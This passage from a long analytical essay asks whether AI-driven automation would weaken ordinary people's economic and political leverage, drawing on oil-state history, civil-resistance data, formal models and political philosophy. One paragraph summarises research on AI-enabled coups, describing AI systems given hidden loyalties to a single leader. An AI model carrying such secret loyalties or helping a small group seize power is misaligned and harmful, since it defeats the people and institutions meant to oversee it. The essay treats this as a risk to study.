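Oil has never freed a government from needing people altogether, because somebody has to run the wells, collect the money and guard the palace. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of December they had stopped the country's exports. The Shah left Iran a few weeks later. He had a large army and the oil income that was supposed to make a ruler independent, but he needed workers and soldiers to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, a government could become more independent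 of its people than any oil state has been.

Other differences make the comparison look too gloomy. Much of the income from AI may arise in rich, long-established democracies such as the United States, where oil seems to do least harm. Their citizens already have parties, courts, pensions and the habit of voting, which most people in the oil dictatorships had never had. Oil appears to make political rights harder to win, but that is weak evidence that a new source of income would take existing rights away.

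Private companies would receive most AI income unless governments owned or taxed them heavily. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil only began to hold back democracy once governments took the profits from companies. That may not be a reason to leave AI income in private hands, because AI companies could lobby at home, whereas the oil companies of the 1950s were mostly foreign to the countries where they drilled. But if governments taxed AI companies and a few firms came to provide most of the state's revenue, the government might listen to those firms more than to its voters.

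The most serious problem with comparing AI to oil is that oil usually adds income to an economy without making its existing workers unnecessary. A Norwegian nurse was as hard to replace after the discovery of oil as before it. AI could give a government a new source of income while also removing its need for nurses, taxpayers and soldiers. Old democracies have coped well with new income of this kind, but none has yet had to cope with both changes at once.

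## Could people without work still force concessions by protest or revolt?

People can threaten a ruler without producing anything the ruler wants. Fear of revolution was a major reason the vote was extended in nineteenth-century Europe, and an armed rebellion helped bring schools to Oman. People without jobs can join a crowd as easily as workers can, so large crowds might still threaten rulers after automation. But crowds have usually won because people the ruler relied on stopped cooperating, and only rarely by defeating armies. Automation could replace many of the people rulers rely on.

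### How a crowd beats an army

Political scientists use the term civil resistance for unarmed campaigns of protest, boycotts, strikes and refusal to obey. Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth said in an interview for the Belfer Center that every government depends on many people to maintain the status quo, and becomes vulnerable when they start to ask whether cooperating is still in their interest.

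Some protesters do work that a country can't go without. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and the government shut all but three of its checkpoints. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, argues that such strikes are hard to break because the strikers' work keeps food, transport and hospitals going. A march takes less organising than a general strike but hurts the government less.

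Rulers facing a revolt depend on the soldiers, police and officials who carry out their orders. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević fell. Soldiers risk prison if they disobey alone but are fairly safe if the rest of the regiment joins them, so refusals can spread quickly once they begin. Large crowds from all parts of society make refusal more likely, partly because soldiers may have friends and relatives among them. Shooting unarmed people can also turn the public, foreign governments and the ruler's own supporters against the regime.

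### How often campaigns succeed

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success.

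Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, civil servants or other civilians may have changed sides instead, as they did in many of the European revolutions of 1989. It is also hard to tell how much defections contribute to victory, because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is about to fall anyway.

The data probably overstate how often civil resistance succeeds, because governments crush some movements so early that nobody records them. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this as the study's major limitation. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns do substantially better than violent ones. They do not dispute that unarmed crowds have brought down governments in many cases.

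Nonviolent revolutions succeed less often than they used to. Their success rate reached 65 per cent in the 1990s, but Chenoweth puts it below 34 per cent since 2010. Only 8 per cent of violent revolutions succeeded in the same period. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a newer version of the data, dates the decline from 2001. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard reports that governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. Its figure differs from Chenoweth's partly because it covers movements demanding democracy, while Chenoweth's also includes campaigns for independence.

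Governments have learned to infiltrate movements, provoke them into violence and track their members online, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the decline. Peak participation in the average campaign fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers rely more on demonstrations, which they can call at short notice through social media, and less on strikes. More than half of nonviolent movements now have a violent fringe, compared with about a third before 2010. Movements that use strikes less have done worse. This suggests that strikes gave movements much of their strength, but the evidence is weak because so many other things changed at the same time.

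### Peasants and factory workers

Who protests also seems to matter. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social make-up of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than others did, and this result held up well against other explanations. The evidence on middle-class movements was mixed. In a summary published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the researchers add that peasant revolts rarely led to democratic reform, perhaps because peasants lacked either the power to change the regime or the wish to make it democratic.

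Peasants often made up most of the population and grew its food, so they had numbers and the country needed them. Factory workers had other advantages. They could stop production together, they often had unions, and they lived in cities, where governments could hardly ignore them. The study can't separate these advantages. If the workers won mainly by striking, people without jobs would lose what made those movements effective. If they won because they had organisations and lived close together, unemployed people in cities could keep much of that strength if they found something other than the workplace to organise around.

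### A model of revolt and repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) analyses how owners would respond if automation made workers more likely to revolt. In the model, capitalists own all the machines and workers live on wages. Capitalists lose everything they have if a revolt succeeds.

Each worker has a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is and joins the revolt if it looks weak enough. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join. Workers who join give up their wages, so better pay discourages revolt. The reward for taking part in a successful revolt grows in line with the income from capital. When the model is solved, the chance that the regime survives comes out as

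(total wages ÷ total income from capital) ÷ β

where β measures how strongly the prospect of success tempts workers to revolt. Suppose output is 100 and β is 2.5. If workers receive 60 and owners 40, the regime has a 60 per cent chance of survival. If workers receive only 30, the chance drops to 17 per cent.

Any one firm has almost no effect on the risk of revolt, so each firm automates whenever machines are cheaper. Together they automate more than is good for them. The owners expect to keep 24 in the first case (60 per cent of 40) but only 12 in the second (17 per cent of 70). They would therefore like somebody to restrain them all. In the model, this is the role of a "capitalist state", a government that acts for the owners as a group.

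The first of this state's three tools is to limit automation. If it had no other tool, it would choose the level of automation that maximises total wages, even though it cares only about the owners. This is because the owners' expected income, which is their income times the chance of keeping it, equals total wages divided by β. Acemoglu and colleagues retell a story about the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for inventing a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because poor people needed the work.

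The second tool is redistribution. The state taxes all income and spends the money on public services, which workers lose if they join a revolt. The third is repression, which costs a fixed fraction of output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a low level, however unequal the society is.

The table applies the paper's formulas to an output of 100. Each unit spent on services is worth three units to workers. Repression costs 60 and leaves a 5 per cent chance that a revolt succeeds. To keep the example simple, total output and the labour share are the same under both policies.

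| | Labour share 30% | Labour share 10% | Labour share 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With redistribution** | | | |
| Tax rate that suits the owners best | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Owners' income after tax | 39 | 47 | 50 |
| Chance that the regime survives | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Owners' expected income | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| **With repression** | | | |
| Owners' income after paying for it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Chance that the regime survives | 95% | 95% | 95% |
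| Owners' expected income | 9.5 | 28.5 | 38 |

The owners do far better by sharing when the labour share is 30 per cent. As the labour share falls, they pay higher taxes and still face a greater risk of losing everything, while repression still costs 60. They prefer repression once the labour share is below about 8 per cent.

In the full model, the state also chooses how much to automate. Under redistribution it holds automation back, because lost wages make revolt more tempting. Under repression it doesn't have to worry about revolt, so it automates even beyond the point of maximum output in order to give owners a bigger share. The paper's main result is that automation and repression each make the other more attractive to the state.

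There are two exceptions. If capital is very scarce, there is too little automation to make sharing expensive. If the threat of revolt is quite weak, modest redistribution can contain it. In the example with no labour income left, redistribution would be the better choice only if it kept the regime in power more than 76 per cent of the time, rather than 60.

Acemoglu and colleagues then let capital build up over time. Unless the threat is weak, a society either represses from the start or redistributes at first and switches to repression once it has accumulated enough machines. Years of generous public services would therefore be weak evidence that they would last. Letting firms invent new tasks for people doesn't change the point at which the state turns to repression.

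A democracy in this model is in danger for much the same reason. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the state can collect, so owners compare that tax with what they would lose through a coup followed by repression. With the numbers above and a very large stock of machines, owners would choose a coup if voters could tax away more than 62 per cent of their income. A coup is less likely if the state can't collect much tax, but voters then gain less from having the vote.

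### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the reward for revolt grows with the owners' wealth, so workers on a comfortable income become more rebellious if the owners get richer still. If workers would instead stay at home for any decent income, however rich the owners were, the cost of satisfying them would shrink as a share of a growing economy, while repression would still take the same fraction. In the toy economy, doubling everyone's old wage would cost 0.2 per cent of output and repression would cost 60 per cent, so sensible owners would pay the workers, which would reverse the result.

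People mind inequality as well as poverty, so the truth may lie between these two assumptions. But someone with a good home and secure health care has a lot to lose by fighting. In the model, an extra unit of income is worth as much to a rich worker as to a poor one, which probably overstates how eager well-off people would be to revolt.

The model's assumption that repression has a fixed cost matters almost as much. A government can send police to a few angry towns, but it may need an army in every city if the whole country is angry. If repression cost more as inequality grew, it could lose its advantage. The model also rules out mixing the two policies, because repression alone already reduces the risk to its minimum. Real governments often mix them, as Oman did and as Brazil did during its land protests in the 1990s.

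In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the nineteenth century, fear of revolt led rulers to share power. In *Automation and Repression*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, a similar fear leads rulers to repress instead. The Mexican state used force against miners who protested that machines would replace them, whereas the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding ways to compensate the miners. Acemoglu and colleagues say that systematic evidence on how automation affects politics is still needed.

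Strikes play no part in the model because the workers who might revolt are too small a group for their absence to affect production. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore comes from assuming that owners can buy effective repression if they are willing to pay for it, not from workers losing the power to stop the economy. Until now, owners have had to pay people to carry out that repression.

### When machines do the policing

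Acemoglu and colleagues justify the fixed cost of repression by noting that a state needs forces trained and willing to act against protesters. They add that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. If the cost of repression in the example fell from 60 to 30, owners would already prefer repression at a labour share of 30 per cent, where they could expect 38 instead of 33. They would also prefer a coup to a democratic tax of more than about a third.

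If machines replaced human soldiers, the size of a protest would matter less. Size has mattered largely because a larger crowd raises the chance that a soldier refuses to fire and that others follow. Machines built to obey the ruler would carry out the same order against a hundred people or a million, so a larger crowd would have to win in some other way, such as by blocking roads or turning other powerful people against the ruler. Staying peaceful would also be less effective, since it works partly by making soldiers reluctant to attack.

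Replacing human labour with AI would also make it easier for a small group to seize power in the first place. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a coup today needs many people's cooperation, and that AI could do their work. They worry about AI systems that officials openly make loyal to one leader, systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Either a head of government or an outsider could seize power this way.

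Needing fewer people could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If each person who knows about a plot has a 3 per cent chance of giving it away, one that needs 100 people would stay secret only about 5 per cent of the time, while one that needs five would stay secret about 86 per cent of the time. The real chances would vary from person to person, but the smaller plot would still have an advantage.

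No ruler yet has an army that can operate without people. Machines still need people to repair, supply and direct them, and for a long time a country could rely on a few thousand technicians to do the work of a large army. Each technician's refusal would then do more damage than one soldier's does now. But a ruler would find it much easier to watch a few thousand people and pay them well than to keep a whole army loyal, and the technicians might have little in common with the protesters.

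Christiano suggested that machines might also uphold the law more reliably than people do. Whether an automated army did so would depend on who controlled its design and later updates. Protesters would have little influence over those decisions unless they had won it beforehand.

### Why rulers might still give way

Protesters would have AI too. If capable systems were cheap, as in Carvalho's scenario in which the leading companies have no lasting advantage, a small movement could get the legal advice, translation and planning that only large organisations can afford today. In December 2025, the Ash Center held a meeting on how AI could help pro-democracy movements. Social media is a discouraging precedent, though. It helped activists gather huge crowds, but Chenoweth notes that it also helped governments watch them and spread propaganda, and movements' success rates fell as organisers came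 to depend on it. A government would also usually have more computing power than its opponents and the ability to imprison them.

Divisions among the powerful may give people a better chance. Acemoglu and colleagues treat owners as a single group, but real owners compete for contracts and fear each other. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler with a machine army would still have to worry about ministers who could take command of it, and a minister planning a coup might want the public's support.

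Insiders don't always have a reason to side with the public. Many white business owners in South Africa came to support the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. The strikes and boycotts hurt them because they depended on black workers and customers. Owners who depended on neither would need another motive, such as conscience or fear for their own safety under an unchecked ruler.

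Foreign governments can also help protest movements. Stephan and Chenoweth found that open support from another state made campaigns more than three times as likely to succeed against a repressive opponent, while international sanctions had no measurable effect. But other states help when it suits them. Bahrain's monarchy had American backing when it crushed a nonviolent movement in 2011, and Russia responded to the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

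A hostile population is a nuisance even to a ruler who doesn't need its work. People who hate the government can damage power lines, hide its enemies or help a foreign invader, and guarding against this takes resources that might win their goodwill instead. But AI might make repression as cheap as generosity, and a ruler who could easily afford either would have little material reason to choose one over the other.

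## Can political power be reduced to economic power?

People who can't win a revolt may still be able to win an election. Nobody needs a job to vote, and a benefit recipient's vote counts as much as a factory owner's. How far the vote would protect people who had lost their economic power depends on how closely political and economic power are connected. Economic power here means influence over others that comes from what people produce, own or spend. Political power means influence over the decisions that bind everyone in a society, such as its laws and taxes.

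Someone who says that political power comes down to economic power may mean any of three things:

- Economic power causes political power. Money pays for lobbyists and election campaigns, and a strike can bring down a minister, so people who gain economic power tend to gain political power too.
- Economic power is necessary for political power. Whatever the law promises, nobody keeps a say for long without it.
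- Political power consists entirely of economic power. Votes and laws only reflect who owns what and who needs whom.

If economic power is only one of several causes of political power, people who lose their work will lose some influence but may make up for it in other ways. If economic power is necessary for political power, they will eventually lose all their influence. If political power is nothing more than economic power, they will lose all their influence at once, and strengthening courts or elections in advance could not help them.

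Even if political power requires economic power, people can have economic power as owners or customers. Someone living on dividends, for example, has some without working. The pessimistic conclusion applies to people who have no work and little property, and whose spending money comes from payments that somebody else can stop.

### Marx's economic foundation

Karl Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), gave the best-known account of politics as a product of economic life. At each stage in the development of a society's productive forces, such as its tools and skills, people enter into particular relations of production, which determine who owns the land and machines and who works for whom. These relations form "the real foundation, on which arises a legal and political superstructure". When the productive forces outgrow the existing property relations, a period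 of revolution begins, and law and politics change sooner or later.

AI would greatly change the productive forces. Modern democracy grew up in economies where owners had to hire most of the population, so on Marx's theory it may not outlast those economies. But Marx also thought capitalism was creating the material conditions for a society without class conflict, so a follower could expect automation to lead to common ownership of the machines instead of rule by a few owners.

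Marx wrote that production "conditions" political life, which is a weaker claim than saying that politics can be reduced to production. In an 1890 letter, *Engels to J. Bloch*, his collaborator Friedrich Engels rejected the idea that only economics mattered. He thought law, politics and religion also shaped events, although economic life prevailed in the end.

If laws can shape the economy, it is harder to see why the economy should count as the foundation. The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered with a functional explanation. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and on Cohen's reading of Marx, a society has certain laws because such laws help its economic structure work. Even before anyone passed such a law, it was true that it would help, and that fact explains the law. The explanation therefore doesn't require a later benefit to cause an earlier law.

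If democracy lasts because it keeps a workforce cooperative, it would have no reason to last once automation had replaced the workforce. But something would still have to remove it, because a law can stay in force for centuries after it has lost its purpose, unlike a bird's features, which natural selection removes when they stop helping. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between states would remove democracy, but that pressure is weak if elections cost a rich country almost nothing.

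### A loop between wealth and influence

In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Bell and Korinek rely only on the claim about causes. They describe a feedback loop between inequality and weak democracy. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they explain that high inequality gives elites more influence and encourages corruption, populism and public discontent. The weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, which grows further. They think AI could speed up this loop by displacing large numbers of workers, and that society could settle into a state with much wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary people.

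How far such a loop goes depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose AI raises the richest group's share of national income by 10 percentage points, and each extra point helps the group win policies that add another half a point. The increases of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 points. If each point added 0.8 of a point, the total would be 50. If each point added a whole point or more, the increases would never shrink, and the loop would continue until the group had all the national income or something else stopped it.

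Bell and Korinek want to weaken both halves of the loop. To limit inequality, they suggest stronger unions and a tax system that doesn't favour machines over staff. To protect democracy, they suggest public funding for election campaigns and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. These political reforms could work only if institutions can partly resist wealth, and therefore only if political power is not entirely economic. Unions and changes to payroll taxes help only while employers still want staff. If AI creates lasting unemployment, Bell and Korinek say, governments may need other ways to distribute income and should not make people work for benefits.

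In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) assumes that the owners of advanced technology hold all the political power. He calls them oligarchs and asks whether they would ever choose to share. In his model, people buy necessities first and move on to luxuries as they get richer. AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone except the oligarchs earns the same unskilled wage.

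Suppose this wage buys ten kinds of goods, each of which sells for 1 and costs the oligarchs 0.5 to make. The maker of the third good already sells to everybody and wants no taxes. The maker of the twelfth sells nothing until people have an income of 12, and so wants a basic income of 2, which requires a one-third tax on all profits. People get the basic income if the maker of the twelfth good controls policy, but if all the oligarchs compete by lobbying, makers of necessities can win and set redistribution at zero.

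The technology is the same in both cases, and ordinary people have no political power in either, but what ordinary people receive depends on how the oligarchs make decisions. So even here, the economy alone doesn't determine the outcome. However, the oligarchs share only so that people can buy from them, and would lose this motive if they could prosper without mass customers.

### Mann's four sources of power

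The sociologist Michael Mann rejected Marx's claim that power rests on an economic foundation. His history of power, *The Sources of Social Power*, distinguishes four sources. Ideological power comes from offering meaning and shared values, economic power from organising production and trade, and political power from regulating life within a territory. The fourth source is military power, and *Michael Mann on power* (2013), a review of the project, quotes his later definition of it as "the social organization of concentrated and lethal violence". The four sources constantly affect each other, but Mann argues that no single one can determine the overall structure of a society.

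In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist William Domhoff compares power to energy, which can change form but has no original form. Wealth can buy political office, a religious movement can raise an army, and an army can seize the state. A new way of fighting can also change politics without any new way of producing things. Between 1302 and 1315, for example, disciplined foot soldiers with spears defeated mounted knights in a series of battles. European nobles, who had protected their own estates until then, increasingly had to rely on the state's standing army.

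A defender of Marx could reply that political power still depends on economic power because soldiers have to eat. Domhoff notes that until recent times, an army could carry only enough food for a march of 50 or 60 miles and then had to live off the countryside. Such an army needed farmers, but it could take their grain without offering anything in return. If economic power means having something that others want to buy or hire, the army had political power without economic power. If economic power also includes anything people can seize by force, political power will always seem to require it, but only because the definition now includes the other sources of power.

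Mann and Domhoff accept that economic power can dominate, but they disagree with Marx that it always must. Mann argues in his *Introduction* (2010) to the second volume that economic and military power mattered most in the eighteenth-century West, and Domhoff thinks economic power comes first in the United States today.

People without work could lose their political power even if Marx was wrong to think it comes from economic power. Mann describes how ordinary people became a political force in the early twentieth century, when they worked together in factories, served in mass armies, joined mass parties and took up popular ideologies. They had gained economic, military, political and ideological power. AI could weaken their hold on all four by replacing soldiers, officials and campaigners as well as factory workers.

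### Formal and actual power

Economists often distinguish formal political power, which the law grants, from actual political power, which comes from wealth, force or organisation. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses this distinction to explain why a new constitution may change very little. When the law gives more people the vote, elites lose formal power, so they have more reason to invest in actual power.

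Suppose a tax cut is worth 100 to a country's owners. While only owners can vote, it is sure to pass without lobbying. Once everyone can vote, its chance of passing falls to 40 per cent. If the owners can raise that to 90 per cent by spending 20 on lobbying, the spending gains them 50 on average. The wider vote has then reduced the chance of a tax cut by only 10 percentage points. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result a captured democracy, where elections continue but economic policy favours the elite. They also find conditions in which the elite's extra effort cancels out the whole effect of widening the vote.

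Black men's economic importance did not protect their right to vote in the American South after the Civil War. A constitutional amendment of 1870 banned states from denying men the vote because of their race. White elites then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most black men from voting, even though planters still depended on their labour.

The idea of captured democracy, in which elites pay to offset the vote, counts against the claim that political power is entirely economic power, because elites would not pay if the vote made no difference. The idea is much less reassuring about automation. If the owners' income grew tenfold and the tax cut became worth 1,000, they could spend up to 500 on the same lobbying and still come out ahead. The theoretical paper *Automation and redistribution* models this kind of contest, with firms and workers dividing limited resources between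 production and political influence. Workers who have lost their wages have little to put into either.

### Power at work and power in a vote

The Shapley value, which assigns each person the average of what they add to a group, can measure power in both production and voting. For example, an owner and two workers might produce 100 together, 60 with only one of the workers, and nothing without the owner.

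The value is the average of what each person adds across the six possible orders in which the three could arrive one at a time. A worker who arrives before the owner adds nothing. One who arrives after the owner but before the other worker adds 60, and one who arrives last adds 40. Each worker adds 60 in one order, 40 in two orders and nothing in the other three, for an average of 140 ÷ 6, or 23.3. The owner gets the remaining 53.3. If machines then let the owner produce 100 alone, neither worker adds anything in any order, and both get 0.

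When the same three people decide something by majority vote, whoever arrives second turns one vote into a majority. Each person arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the voting power, with or without the machines.

Suppose next that the machines produce 100 and a majority may tax away up to half of it. The two workers can vote together to collect 50, or one of them can side with the owner to block the tax. The Shapley value, which accounts for both possibilities, is 16.7 for each worker.

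| | Owner | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the owner needs workers | 53.3 | 23.3 |
| Output when machines produce 100 alone | 100 | 0 |
| Share of power in a majority vote | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of power if votes go by wealth and the owner has most of it | All | None |
| Output when machines produce 100 and a majority can tax half | 66.7 | 16.7 |

With the vote, workers who add nothing to production still get a third of the output between them. They would get 25 each if they always voted together, but the owner can offer one of them a separate deal. These figures assume the owner pays the tax when the workers win. If the owner can ignore the result, the workers again get 0.

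How a society allocates votes could also affect how much it automates. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, compare a democracy, where each person has one vote, with a plutocracy, where each dollar counts as one vote. In their model, automation raises productivity but reduces labour's share of income, so how much automation households want depends on whether they live mainly on wages or on income from capital.

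Suppose ten households earn equal wages, but one owns 82 per cent of the capital and the others own 2 per cent each. Automation would raise total output from 100 to 110 and cut total wages from 60 to 50. The income of each ordinary household would fall from 6.8 to 6.2, while the wealthy household's would rise from 38.8 to 54.2. Nine of the ten households would vote against automation, but if votes were proportional to wealth, the wealthy household could approve it alone. If all ten owned equal amounts of capital, each household's income would rise from 10 to 11, and all would vote in favour.

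Jacobs and Zamparelli find that when wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democracy automates less than a competitive market would, and a plutocracy may automate too much. The difference in automation between the two political systems grows as wealth becomes more concentrated. They also find that, under plausible conditions, the market automates more than is best for society. In their model, fitted to American data, changing the voting system can shift the labour share substantially.

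In this model, political power changes economic power, which is the reverse of what Marx's account emphasises. But the model compares voting systems that already exist, so it can't show whether concentrated wealth would turn a democracy into a plutocracy. Its voters also restrict automation to protect their wages. People who had already lost their wages would do better to allow automation and tax the profits, provided the owners still had to pay.

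### What keeps a vote in force

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum essay, bluntly argues that political power requires economic power. It claims that strikes, boycotts and votes work only while human labour is scarce enough to matter economically, although its author is less certain of this than of the rest of the argument. This is clearly true of strikes. Election officials can count ballots whether or not the voters' labour is needed, but getting the losers to accept the result is harder.

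A president who wants to ignore an election needs many officials, judges and police to cooperate, as does a ruler facing a revolt. Those people can protect the vote by refusing, even if the economy doesn't depend on their work.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes three ways in which AI could undermine the material conditions that give democratic institutions their power: better surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and total control over an army of autonomous weapons. Only the reduced need for labour is mainly economic. Elections might be safer in a country with automated factories but human judges, police and election officials than in one with automated police that still needed factory workers. AI's effect on democracy may therefore depend heavily on the order in which machines take over different jobs.

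AI could also give voters more control over the people they elect. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, proposes AI agents that would follow council meetings, track what representatives do between elections and warn citizens about decisions that affect them. Most people don't have time to do this themselves, which is one reason politicians can ignore them.

The essay acknowledges that this is still far from working. In one of the author's experiments, an AI system gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse it. In another, a group of AI agents expanded their own constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. Better agents may overcome both problems, but they would still run on systems that a few companies own. If a citizen asked an agent to file a complaint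 against the company that operates it, the company could change how the agent behaves. If voters relied on such agents, their formal power would depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain.

### Deciding what the machines should do

The economist Patrick Francois (2019) argues in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* that political work will remain even if machines do everything else better than people. He assumes that machines run all production, invent their own successors and have reliable safeguards against going rogue, but says somebody must still decide what goals they should pursue.

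Nobody can settle the machines' goals once and for all, because people's knowledge and values change. Suppose a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare. By 2050, most people may have come to believe that other mammals matter as much as humans do. The machines would still be following their 2035 goal, which may have led them to treat animals badly in ways that few people understand. Some people would have to find out what the machines had been doing and explain it to the public. Others would have to work out what citizens now wanted and change the machines' instructions. Machines could help with this work, but Francois thinks they couldn't take it over, because people would be arguing about the goals the machines follow.

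He also points to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three goals A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A more intelligent machine couldn't discover what this group "really" wants, because the group's votes don't produce a consistent ranking. The group still has to choose a procedure for deciding and continue to debate its goals.

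This is a good argument that self-government will always take human effort, but it doesn't show that everyone will take part. A dictator alone could revise the machines' goals, and the factories would run just as well. Francois expects the most political work in what he calls inclusive societies, where all citizens share the income from machines and have a say in the machines' goals. People there have this work because they already have power, so the work can't be the source of that power.

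Francois notes that Soviet elites ruled for decades after losing the cooperation of the masses, even without intelligent robots to help them. He also argues that once machines do all the inventing, a country could take them into public ownership without slowing growth, because it would no longer need to reward human inventors. But the countries most likely to develop such machines are those that protect property and tax success lightly, and they may find it especially hard to change those policies.

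### Governments and voters against technology companies

Conflicts over AI give a limited test of whether wealth decides political questions. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a large market for the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia was rich and its chips were in high demand, but it could no longer sell its best ones there without a licence, so a government with legal authority can evidently overrule a powerful company.

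The US government did so while the economy still depended on human labour. Its revenue came largely from taxes on people's incomes, and it relied on human officials to enforce the rules. The executive also made those rules without a public vote. A state that can overrule an AI company may be able to protect its citizens, but it could also use that power against them.

Local politics gives ordinary people a more direct say. In some American towns and counties, residents have blocked or delayed data centres by pressuring elected councils. Opponents often complain about electricity bills, water use and noise.

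These cases count against the idea that votes only reflect wealth, since the companies were far richer than the towns. But other towns have approved data centres, and a company that loses in one place can try to build in another. The residents also lived in an economy that needed workers, so we can't tell from their success whether anyone would respect the votes of people whose work and taxes no longer mattered.

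*AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which makes regulatory capture (getting regulators to serve the industry) more attractive to technology companies. Fixed assets also give local people some leverage that doesn't come from their work, because a company can't move a finished data centre to a friendlier town. They have this leverage for as long as the law requires developers to get their permission.

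## What is the difference between being owed something and being able to demand it?

Parents owe their newborn food, even though the baby can't work, vote, strike or hire a lawyer. A gang running a protection racket can make shopkeepers pay, although they owe it nothing. If people lost their bargaining power, they would be able to demand less from those who own the machines or run the state, but that wouldn't by itself settle what they are owed.

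A being has moral standing if its interests matter morally for their own sake, whatever it can do for or to others. A baby has moral standing, but on most views a company doesn't. The interests of its staff and shareholders matter, but letting the company close doesn't wrong the company itself. Yet a company can win a tax cut by threatening to move a factory abroad, while a baby can't threaten anybody. So moral standing doesn't give anyone bargaining power, nor is bargaining power evidence of moral standing.

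A legal right can let people demand what they are owed. A tenant whose lease promises repairs can demand them, provided a court will hear the case and the landlord will obey the ruling. If either condition fails, the landlord still owes the repairs, but the tenant goes without them.

Philosophers disagree about whether justice covers people who have no power. Some see justice as a set of rules that benefit everyone who keeps them, which gives little basis for including people who can neither help nor harm anyone. Others think justice matters most for those people.

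### Justice as mutual advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates the first view with an example by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two soldiers with mortars are holding a mountain pass, and each outcome is scored from 0 to 3 for each soldier. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will probably get hurt (2 each). If both run, the enemy catches them (1 each). If only one runs, he escapes (3) and the other dies (0). Each does better by running, whatever the other does, so both run and get 1 when they could have had 2. A rule against desertion, backed by punishment, would leave both better off.

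The rule is worth having because each soldier needs the other. If one of them could hold the pass alone with a mortar, he would have no reason to accept a rule that kept him at his post for the other man's sake.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called a man's worth his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, which depends on how much they need it. But he thought the strong couldn't safely ignore everyone else, because people were roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or by joining forces with others. He added that people who consider themselves equals will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone has to grant them equality whether or not nature made them equal. Both arguments assume that the strong can't protect themselves completely, so machines that guarded their owners day and night would weaken both.

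In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so feeble that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would have no rights or property against us, so they would keep their belongings only as long as we let them.

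Hume imagines rational creatures too weak to resist us. He thinks we should be kind to them for their own sake, so they have moral standing. But they have no claim of justice, because he thinks rules of justice exist only where they are useful to the people who keep them. People whose work and resistance no longer mattered could find themselves in the same position.

Hume's real-life examples were animals, Native Americans and women. He said that Europeans had felt tempted to treat Native Americans in this way, and that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that he had relations between the sexes in mind when he made rough equality of power a condition of justice, since his earlier *Treatise* had no such condition. She also points out that adults can agree on rules that give children rights, even though children don't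 make the rules. On her most charitable reading, Hume meant only that powerless people can't depend on such protection. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that nobody could owe them justice.

Hume thought justice would also be pointless if everybody had as much as they could want, because nobody would need property. His argument would apply to an automated economy only if everyone had plenty. If only the owners of machines did, they would have little use for rules about sharing, while everyone else would need them badly.

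### Gauthier's bargain

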